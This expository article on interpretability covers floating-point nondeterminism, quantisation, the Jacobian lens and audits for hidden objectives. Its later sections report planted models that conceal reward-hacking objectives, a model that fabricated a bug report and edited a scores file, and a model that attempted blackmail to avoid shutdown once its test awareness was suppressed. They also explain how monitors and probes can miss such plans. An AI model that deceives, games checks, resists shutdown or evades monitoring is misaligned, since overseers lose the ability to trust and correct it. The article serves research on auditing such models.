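ARC's best result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates an MLP's average output from its weights without running it. For example, if a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x+4y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, then $3x+4y$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, and the neuron's average output is $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 1.99. After the first layer,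 the distributions are no longer exact bell curves, so the algorithm passes forward the averages, the correlations between neurons and as many finer corrections, called cumulants, as the desired accuracy requires.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tested its algorithm on random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, which have about 330,000 weights. In some cases the algorithm was as accurate as sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though it often took longer to run because nobody had optimised the code. The advantage was greater for rare events. Using about as much arithmetic as $N$ samples, the algorithm sometimes estimated the probability of an event 100 times rarer than one in $N$ to within 30%. $N$ samples would almost always miss such an event.

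These results depend on the weights being random. The theorems bound the error on average over random networks, so the error for any particular network could be much larger. Training also creates the kind of relations between neurons that the algorithm leaves out. ARC hopes to collect these relations while the network trains and supply them to the algorithm as "advice".

So far this is mostly a plan. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that they lack even "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". He also writes that most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no feasible analysis reveals more than its inputs and outputs. The same would apply to a network's finished weights, which is one reason ARC wants to watch the training itself.

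### Which weights a claim has to cover

A guarantee has to take every weight into account. A proof that skipped a weight would have to hold for any value of that weight, and since removing a single weight can ruin Llama-7B, such a proof would usually prove nothing. Yip and colleagues therefore treat a running time proportional to the number of weights as the theoretical minimum. People don't have to understand every weight, because a computer can check the parts they don't understand. Even the shortest proofs by Gross and colleagues multiply out the matrices that do the copying, because the team found no way to bound them with less computation. But the less people understand, the more the computer has to check, and for a large model the checking soon becomes impossible.

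One can support a claim about the typical case without understanding the model's weights. Testing a model on random inputs doesn't require looking at them at all. Wu and colleagues' algorithm uses every weight in its arithmetic, but nobody has to find out what any of them is for. In both cases the claim may fail for a rare input or an unusual network, and a model with a hidden trigger is an unusual network that behaves differently on a rare input.

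All the networks in this work are tiny. The proofs of accuracy apply to models with about 8,300 weights, and the bound on a neuron layer applies to a network with roughly 210,000 weights. The random networks are slightly larger, but they don't perform a useful task. Even the small language model that Braun and colleagues decomposed has about 300 times as many weights as the largest of these trained networks. Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether their approach can work for larger models. They think the answer depends largely on whether mechanistic interpretability can work for those models.

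## Arithmetic and hardware beneath the weights

A bound derived from a network's weights describes a mathematical function in which every sum is exact. A deployed model computes that function on particular chips, which round nearly every intermediate result. Two runs with the same weights and prompt can therefore produce different activations, and sometimes different text. Even a complete account of the weights would not cover these differences, so it would lack part of what Creel calls run transparency.

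### How the order of addition changes a sum

Many language models run in bfloat16 (BF16), a format that stores each number in 16 bits, of which only seven hold the digits after the leading 1. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even numbers. The exact sum of 256 and 1 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule, round-to-even, picks the neighbour whose last stored bit is zero, here 256. The result of adding 1 twice therefore depends on where one starts:

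$$(256+1)+1 \;\to\; 256+1 \;\to\; 256, \qquad 256+(1+1) \;\to\; 256+2 \;\to\; 258.$$

Chips often keep running totals in a more precise format, which reduces rounding errors but doesn't eliminate them. Even in the 32-bit format FP32, the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 depends slightly on the order in which they are added.

| Format | Bits for digits | Step between 256 and 512 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
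| FP32 | 23 | 0.00003 | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.25 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 7 | 2 | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 3 | 32 | 448 |

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) measured the rounding noise in one model and found it exactly eight times as large in BF16 as in FP16. This is the expected ratio, because BF16 has three fewer mantissa bits than FP16.

The order of addition depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out an operation such as matrix multiplication on a chip. To add 100 numbers, a kernel can give them all to one core, or give 20 to each of five cores and add the subtotals. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the choice often depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. A large batch has enough sums to keep every core busy, but a small one may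 leave cores idle unless the kernel splits each sum among them. The number of other people using a service can therefore change how it rounds the numbers for your prompt.

Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gives the same result to the last bit. For ordinary language-model inference, Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects the more popular explanation that outputs vary because parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. The server's output is determined by the full set of requests it is handling, which no single user knows. Hardware also matters, because spreading a model over more chips changes how the sums are divided, and different types of chip may add in different orders.

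### From a rounding error to a different answer

At temperature zero, a model's software always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Once one token differs, the model computes every later token from different text, so further differences follow.

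These splits happen when the leading tokens are nearly tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show an example in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For a 7-billion-weight reasoning model on a set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across the combinations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. In BF16, the standard deviation of its answer length on the same problem averaged about 9,200 tokens.

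The accuracy figure looks worse than it is because the test had only 30 questions, so each answer was worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was only about one point, although more than 90% of the answers differed at some point between combinations. Rounding changes a model's words much more often than its average score. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) likewise found that switching between BF16 and FP16 changed the output on 59% of maths prompts and 64–70% of coding prompts.

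The Feynman case shows that the weights alone can't always explain a model's answer. An attribution graph might explain why both continuations were likely, but not why eight runs produced the less common one, because that depended on the other requests in the batch. When two tokens are nearly tied, an explanation should therefore predict their probabilities rather than which one is chosen. Similarly, if changing the batch size alters the next token on 2% of prompts, an ablation that alters it equally often may not be evidence that the ablated component matters.

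### What rounding does to features

Activations change less than the text does. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three open models to recognise spam or the sentiment of film reviews, then tested them with other batch sizes and number formats. In BF16, changing the batch size changed the activations by roughly 1% of their length. At the end of the prompt, where the text was the same in every run, only 0.076% of the probes' classifications changed across all the settings compared.

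By the 20th token of the answer, 2.8% of the probes' verdicts had changed, mostly because the runs had generated different text. The rate was 12.9% where the text differed and 0.15% where it matched.

A probe for spam chooses between two well-separated classes, while the model chooses among some 100,000 tokens, and the top few are often nearly tied. In BF16, the same change in batch size altered 0.14% of the probes' classifications at the prompt but 2.1% of the model's first tokens. Khatri expects probes for harder safety tasks to be more sensitive to such changes, because more of their cases lie close to the decision boundary.

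Some measurements are much more fragile than the features. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) found that 75–90% of one small activation difference, measured in BF16, was rounding error. Comparing two conditions removed this error because it was the same in both. Gradients, which many circuit-finding methods use to estimate how much each part of a model matters, can be even more fragile. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) reports that in the lowest layers of Gemma-4-12B, BF16 gradients on image prompts carry almost no information about the FP32 gradients. Noise at least 30 times smaller than BF16's effect on the activations is enough to disrupt most of these gradients. Using FP32 makes such a gradient easier to reproduce, but the gradient probably remains a poor guide to the effect of removing a part.

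Rounded arithmetic can also badly degrade a model whose stored weights are fine. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes this in Pythia-70M. The model's logits share a large offset, with a median of 1,061, which doesn't affect the probabilities because softmax depends only on differences between logits. The top two logits typically differ by 0.73, but BF16 values near 1,061 are 8 apart, so the model can no longer rank its tokens. Perplexity rises from about 95 to about 800, and returns to about 96 when the same BF16 weights are run with FP32 arithmetic. A circuit that failed its tests under BF16 arithmetic might still correctly describe the function that the weights define.

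FP16 avoids this problem at some sizes but introduces another. In Khatri's tests, activations in Gemma-3-4B exceeded FP16's maximum of 65,504, and most of the recorded values were no longer numbers.

### The model analysed and the model served

Researchers often analyse a different version of a model from the one users talk to. For example, reading the attention weights requires software that stores them, but servers usually run "fused" attention, which doesn't. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the two implementations agree almost exactly in FP32 but choose different tokens on 8% of prompts in BF16.

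Quantisation makes a larger difference. Companies often serve copies of a model with weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits. These copies usually still write well, but their features may have changed. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B and read its activations with an SAE trained on the original. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its activations before and after rounding had a correlation above 0.9 on the same tokens.

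| Bits per weight | Features that survived | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 6 bits, every feature still had a correlation of at least 0.5, so rounding had degraded many features but eliminated none. Features with strong peak activations survived best. The perplexity column is weaker evidence, because the original model scored 459 in this test and 46 in a second one, both surprisingly high for Gemma-2-2B. Duan also used a cruder rounding method than most deployed models use, and did not test whether the changed features had different effects. The SAE may be measuring some intact features less accurately.

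Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, quantized models to 8 and 4 bits with common methods and saw no drastic change in neurons. The share of inactive neurons stayed about the same, while the number that contributed strongly to predictions fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in a 4-bit Mistral-7B and rose from 966 to 1,104 in a 4-bit Phi-2. These counts don't show whether the same neurons were inactive or influential before and after quantization.

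A high similarity score can also mislead. A model's "refusal direction" is the difference between its average activations on harmful and on harmless requests, and one study reported a cosine similarity of 0.996 between the original and quantised versions. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, points out that this means little without knowing how precisely anyone measured the direction. Even in a single model, estimates from two halves of the same prompts have an expected similarity of about

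$$\frac{1}{1+4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d},$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts of each kind, $d$ is the length of the activation vector, and $\rho$ is the distance between the two averages divided by the spread in a single coordinate. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, with $n = 89$, $d = 1{,}536$ and $\rho \approx 61$, this gives 0.982.

Varshney compared the original direction with those in 8-bit and 4-bit copies. At 8 bits, the similarity was 0.9999, so the test detected no movement. At 4 bits, it was 0.965, a rotation of about 15 degrees. This was well below the 0.980 similarity between directions computed from two halves of the prompts in the 4-bit copy. Varshney also tested whether the original direction still controls refusals in the quantised model, but withheld the results because nobody had checked the automatic refusal classifier against human judgement.

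Quantising activations as well as weights can delete information. Suppose the largest value in a vector is 70 and a 4-bit format stores only whole numbers from −7 to 7. Each step then represents 10, and every value between −5 and 5 becomes zero. Engineers often rotate the activations first, which spreads such outliers over many coordinates. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, found that even the best settings with rotation raised perplexity by 6–16% and cut accuracy on factual questions by 10–23%. Facts that no other model in the study knew were six to eight times as likely to be lost as facts that all the others knew. An explanation of a model's common behaviour may therefore be more likely to hold for a quantised copy than an explanation of its rare behaviour.

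An automated circuit search run at low precision can fail because of rounding, so its failure is not evidence that the circuit is gone. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, ran such a search on GPT-2's indirect-object task entirely in 8 bits, and it recovered the known circuit much less well. In FP8, adding 8 to 256 gives 256, so the effect of patching one connection can vanish when it is added to a larger sum. Keeping only the part under test in FP32 restored the accuracy and still cut the running time by up to 80%.

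### What exact repetition costs

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is a set of kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size. Its attention kernel always splits 1,000 earlier tokens into three blocks of 256 and one of 232, instead of dividing them evenly among the available cores. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the time rose from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 with a better attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this approach to SGLang, a program for serving models.

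Such kernels still give different results on different kinds of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method for producing identical bits across chip designs by restricting which arithmetic instructions the kernels use. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the server's scheduler and its cache of earlier computations must also be consistent, since they determine what the kernels receive.

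FP32 makes differences rare without requiring a fixed order, but it roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues store the weights in BF16 and convert them to FP32 just before each multiplication. This takes 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverge. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* describes a method that uses even less computation by recomputing only the final logits in FP32, and only in some cases. This adds 1.4% to response time, but many outputs still differ.

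A researcher who only wants the activations behind an answer can save the answer's exact tokens and feed them back through the model. They should also record the number format, quantisation method, software version, batch size, and the type and number of chips. If the served copy is quantised, the most direct way to check that an explanation still applies is to repeat the main interventions on that copy, but outsiders cannot do this when a company keeps the weights private.

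Differences between repeated runs provide information that deterministic kernels remove. With such kernels, every reader of the Feynman answer would see the same birthplace, without learning that a different order of addition could have produced the other wording. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers at a temperature above zero and reporting the average with error bars, or using FP32 if only a single run is feasible.

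## Claims about whole models, and claims that something is absent

A developer deciding whether to release a model rarely needs to know why it wrote "Queens, New York" rather than "New York City". A more pressing question is whether the model will deceive its users, and the answer has to hold for prompts nobody has tried. Researchers use internal evidence to support claims of very different strength:

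| Claim | Example | What it takes to support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents a concept | Its activations distinguish Spanish text from French | A readout that works on new texts, and better than on an untrained copy |
| It uses the representation on this prompt | The representation makes it answer "Spanish" | Changing the representation changes the answer as predicted |
| It uses the representation generally | Questions about authors, greetings and currencies all depend on it | One intervention has the predicted effect on many tasks |
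| It is organised in a certain way | All flexible reasoning depends on one small class of representations | Interventions on the whole class, compared with interventions on the rest |
| It has no mechanism of a certain kind | Nothing in it would make it deceive users | A search that would have found the mechanism if it existed |

The Spanish example comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), which makes an unusually bold claim about how language models are organised. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped its representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". The model then said the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence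 inserted into the text. All four tasks depend on the language of the passage, but only the first two depend on this representation of it. So a claim that a model uses a representation is incomplete unless the tasks are specified.

### The Jacobian lens

An older method, the logit lens, takes the matrix $W_U$ that turns the final residual stream into logits and applies it to earlier layers. This works poorly far from the output, because the remaining layers would still have transformed the vector. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates what those layers do on average:

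$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The fraction is a matrix called a Jacobian. It describes how a tiny change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final residual stream at the same or a later position $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 ordinary prompts, which gives one matrix $J_\ell$ per layer. The lens ranks the whole vocabulary by how strongly an activation tends to promote each token, now or later. Averaging removes effects that an activation has only in one particular context.

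Each token has its own direction in each layer, so each direction is already labeled with a token, unlike the entries of an SAE. The "J-space" consists of the activations you get by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. Without that limit, such sums might produce almost any activation, because there are more tokens than dimensions.

The researchers swap two concepts by measuring how much of each concept's direction an activation contains, then exchanging the two amounts and leaving the rest unchanged. If the first two coordinates of (5, 1, 7) stood for "spider" and "ant", the result would be (1, 5, 7). Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to 6.

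### Testing for a workspace

Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and a small shared workspace whose contents are available to all of them. People can report and reason with what is in the workspace, while the rest runs automatically. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space has a similar role:

| Property | Test | Result |
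|---|---|---|
| Report | Swap the item that the model has picked from a category, such as a sport | The new item reaches the top five outputs in 88% of trials |
| Control | Tell the model to think of something while it copies an unrelated sentence | The concept often appears in the lens; telling the model to ignore it weakens this but does not prevent it |
| Reasoning | Swap the unstated middle step in 50 two-step questions | The predicted answer comes first in 54–70% of trials, depending on the model |
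| General use | Make the same swap under 16 kinds of question | The predicted answer comes first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
| Selectivity | Remove the ten strongest directions at each token | Two-step reasoning collapses, while multiple-choice and sentiment tests hardly change |
| Limited capacity | Count the directions active above chance | About 25 at a time, with less than 10% of the variance |
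| Broadcast | Pass the directions through the next MLP | The MLP amplifies them up to about ten times as much as random directions |

The most informative experiment compares the J-space with everything outside it. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a direction for the middle step without using the lens, by averaging activations over other prompts that implied the same concept. Typically, 10–15% of this direction's variance lay in the J-space. Swapping that part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, but this fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space directions at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect also passed through the J-space.

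The evidence for general use is weaker, with success rates of 40% and 53%. Failures were most common when the lens had barely detected the original concept, as with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its representations of them may not match the lens's directions. Until someone tests which explanation is right, it is hard to say whether the failures are evidence against the account of the model or against the lens.

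Which tasks depend on the J-space is also less clear-cut than Anthropic's summary for general readers suggests. The summary lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not involve the J-space. That fits the multiple-choice results, but removing the J-space directions pushed Sonnet 4.5's score well below the smaller Haiku 4.5's on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with no answers to choose from. The removal harmed performance on maths problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. This makes sense if written steps replace some of what the model would otherwise hold internally.

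The account also led to a successful prediction. If silent reasoning depends on what a model is disposed to say, then training it to say different things when interrupted should change its behaviour even without interruptions. The team trained Haiku 4.5 to write a short ethical reflection when a user interrupted a task to ask for one. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug. On a scale from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting it as real), training lowered the average score of its progress reports from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. On a second test, which used role-play, the removal reversed only part of the improvement.

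The researchers did all of this without interpreting individual weights. The Jacobian depends on all of the later layers' weights, and the broadcast test ran thousands of directions through each MLP, but both methods used the weights in bulk. The J-space is therefore evidence that one can learn something about a model's overall organisation without interpreting most of its weights.

### A set of representations or a workspace

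Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long separate three claims that people can conflate when they use the word "workspace". The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how it affects the rest of the model. The strongest is that this stream connects specialised modules, as in the original global workspace theory.

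They find strong support for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. Their main reservation is that the lens selects directions by their influence on later outputs, so those directions should be unusually influential even if each acts by a separate route. They also doubt that the J-space matches the model's real workspace, if there is one, because a vocabulary contains separate tokens for "dog", "Dog" and "DOG", which presumably share one concept, but may have no single token for "sheepdog".

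The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. The brain sustains its workspace through recurrent loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass. They also asked for evidence of "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of a stimulus into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model mixtures of two country names. In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the network, the activations jumped to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 active directions seemed a lot compared with the three or four items people can hold in mind. In another test, which used a list of unrelated words, only about six words were visible at once across all the layers, and one or two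 in any single layer, which suggests that the directions overlap in meaning.

Gurnee and colleagues concede they did not find clearly separate modules and do not know what causes a representation to enter the J-space. Their main results come from models with private weights, but Neel Nanda's part of the commentary includes an independent replication of some findings on an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on another open model.

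The difference between a set and a workspace matters for monitoring a model. If all deliberate reasoning had to pass through one narrow workspace, watching that workspace would be enough to catch a deliberate plan. But if the lens only finds a set of representations that happen to be readable, a plan could develop outside that set.

### Looking for hidden objectives

The most direct way to test whether internal evidence helps is to hide something in a model and ask people to find it. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. For example, the model would add chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without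 knowing its objective.

Three teams found the objective, using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model, did not find it. This is good evidence that access beyond prompting helps, but the first three teams had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison does not show how much the weights alone helped.

Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to the same model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 readings at the start of answers to all sorts of questions, including "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a version trained without the objective, and the logit lens did not show them in the model with the objective either. But the researchers knew the objective and chose to count these two words because they matched it. The list also included "assistant", "chat" and "prompt", and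 a team that didn't know the objective might or might not have seen that "reward" was significant.

A second planted case shows how hard it can be to interpret a positive result. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about cheating in programming tasks, and then on real programming environments in which it learned to cheat. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". These words already appeared after training on the documents alone, before the model had practised any cheating. The lens may therefore have reflected the content of the documents as much as the model's disposition to cheat. Later safety training weakened the signal but did not remove it.

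Anthropic also uses internal evidence when it assesses models for release, and Gurnee and colleagues describe cases from its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in a program and decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course, and "fake" as it wrote the word "add". In another, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation". These readings support the view that the model represented its actions as deceptive, which would be hard to establish from the actions alone. They don't show how often the lens would produce such words during harmless behaviour, because the researchers selected transcripts in which something had gone wrong.

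For the system card of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a linear probe to detect whether the model represented its situation as a test. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the probe indicated this 8–17% of the time. The range depends on the threshold and on the examples used to train the probe, so it is more useful for comparing tests than for measuring exactly how often the model recognised one.

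A model's good behaviour can be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in an invented company where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In 180 runs, it never attempted blackmail. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 tokens such as "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation". After that, the model said that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%. Some of that increase might come from disturbing the model rather than from hiding the test, since the reported comparison is with an undisturbed model. However, the model treated the shutdown as real in its stated reasons, which supports the researchers' reading. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

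### Why "not found" does not mean "not there"

The model made no blackmail attempts in 180 runs. If the runs were independent, one could be 95% confident that the true rate on those prompts was below 1.7%. But one internal change raised the rate to 7%. The bound applied only while the model could recognise the scenario as a test, and nobody can rely on that condition after release.

Searching inside the model has the same problem, because a mechanism leaves no trace in the activations if the prompts never trigger it. On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens showed nothing unusual in the model trained to cheat on coding tasks, so an auditor who used only those prompts would have passed the model.

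The lens can miss a mechanism even when it is active. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of fixed width, it has to track each line's length, and it breaks the lines in about the right place. But the lens shows no numbers during this task, and swapping the lens directions for one set of numbers with those for another does not move the line breaks. The numbers appear only when a question requires the count. Someone relying on the lens would have wrongly concluded that the model was not counting characters. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised kind of misbehaviour could be just as automatic, and that a plan without a one-word name might not show up clearly either. They do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient.

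SAEs and transcoders can miss a mechanism for other reasons. It may go unnoticed in the reconstruction error, because a backdoor that is active on one text in a million would hardly affect the average error. It may also be spread over dictionary entries that each look harmless.

A search can also stop working because people act on its results. Astral Codex Ten explains that if developers penalise a model during training for activations along one direction, while the concept still helps it earn reward, training tends to store the concept somewhere else. The probe then detects less of the concept even though the model still has it. Using any tool as a training target therefore makes its results weaker evidence that something is absent.

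How much a clean result is worth depends on the miss rate $m$, the share of affected models that a search wrongly passes. If a share $p$ of all models have the mechanism and the search never raises a false alarm, the probability that a model has it despite passing is

$$\frac{pm}{pm + 1 - p}.$$

Suppose one model in ten is affected. If a search misses 25% of affected models, a clean result lowers the probability that a model is affected from 10% to 2.7%. If it misses 90%, the probability falls only to 9.1%. A second search helps a great deal if its misses are independent of the first one's, but not at all if it misses the same models. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of the field, and a clean result can easily create such confidence when the miss rate is unknown.

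### Measuring the miss rate

Researchers can measure how often an audit misses hidden objectives by planting some themselves. They would train several models with hidden objectives, mix them with normal models, and give them all to auditors who do not know which is which. The miss rate is the share of models with hidden objectives that pass the audit, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal models that fail it.

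Measuring how often audits miss a hidden objective requires many models. If auditors found the hidden objective in all of 20 affected models, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit below 1%, they would need about 300 models with no misses. Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with four teams, but only one model with one objective. The game showed that such an audit can succeed, but not how often audits fail on other objectives.

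The planted models must also resemble the ones people worry about, which is harder to achieve. Training a model on documents that describe an objective in words may be what lets a tool that looks for words detect it. An objective that arose gradually from rewards might leave no such trace, so the measured miss rate would be too low for objectives of that kind. Researchers can plant objectives in several ways, including by reward alone, and can train some models to evade the tool being tested. If the miss rate stays similar across these methods, it is more reasonable to expect it to hold for an objective nobody planted. If it varies widely, the average is a poor guide to how often the tool would miss such an objective.

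The other way to support a claim of absence is to narrow it. Researchers can prove that a very small network's error never exceeds a given amount, but they can't yet prove that a large model has no hidden objective. Between these extremes, an auditor can report that the J-lens found no sign of deception in the middle layers of a particular model on a particular set of 10,000 support conversations. This claim is modest, but others can check it and see what it leaves out.

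### What researchers should aim for

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that many risks of AI are hard to assess because nobody can see inside the models, and that researchers are in a race to understand them before they become extremely powerful. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. The goal is sensibly limited to most problems, so meeting it would not support a claim that a problem is absent unless one also knew which problems remained undetectable.

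Eric Ho, whose company Goodfire sells interpretability, agrees about the race and gives reasons to think it can be won. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, he points out that biologists have made great progress with indirect and imperfect measurements, while researchers can measure everything in a network and repeat any experiment. He guesses that fewer than 150 people worked on the subject full-time, so slow progress so far may be weak evidence about what is possible. He wants to trace a problem to its cause and fix it. Before a 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI's testers had felt that something was off, but they had no tool to diagnose the problem.

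In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the aim itself is mistaken. They compare models to the weather, a complex system that meteorologists do not predict by following molecules. A model's weights can take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into a paragraph that a person could grasp. Even if someone did, they argue, the explanation would leave out the rare cases in which models are most dangerous. Researchers at Google DeepMind took months to find a group of components involved in one task in the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla, and the components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would instead work from the top down, finding patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and strengthening or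 suppressing them.

The complaint about the record is fair, and much of the evidence on SAEs supports it. The compression argument is weaker. A lawyer can look up the laws that apply to a case without holding all of a country's laws in mind, and an explanation of a model could work in a similar way if each part could be read separately. The point about rare cases also counts against the top-down approach, because a direction for honesty is an average over examples and will miss unusual forms of dishonesty. Hendrycks and Hiscott can reply that they want to control models rather than certify them, and control can be useful even when imperfect.

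Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a partly similar conclusion from inside the field. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now measures progress on proxy tasks, which can be tested today and stand in for later safety problems. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes or reading a model's written reasoning, and inventing new ones only when those fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet's ability to recognize when it is being tested, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

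Nanda had given another reason a few months earlier, in remarks quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. He said that full understanding had not worked out, and that he saw no realistic way for interpretability to provide the robust guarantees some people want. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast 80,000 Hours, describes the alternative as detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and filling the gaps with other techniques. If those figures applied independently to a single dangerous thought, a monitor would miss it 19% of the time. Occasional misses would matter less for behaviour that recurs, but if the missing 10% are always the same concepts, longer monitoring would not reveal them.

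Critics of the pragmatic turn worry that it will crowd out research aimed at understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers still do the laborious work of looking inside a model but must compete with methods that skip it, so the work that survives is whatever raised a score, whether or not anyone understood more. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The DeepMind team leaves room for curiosity-driven work, but recommends a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check that the result is real.

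The Jacobian lens doesn't fully support any side. It takes little compute and reads representations rather than individual weights, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. But the researchers used it to trace intermediate steps, a kind of explanation that Hendrycks and Hiscott expected to be out of reach. It was developed to find what a model could report, and it also proved useful for auditing. Pragmatic researchers would now want to test whether auditors find more planted objectives with the lens than without it. Supporters of complete understanding should want the same experiment, because it would also show how much the lens misses.
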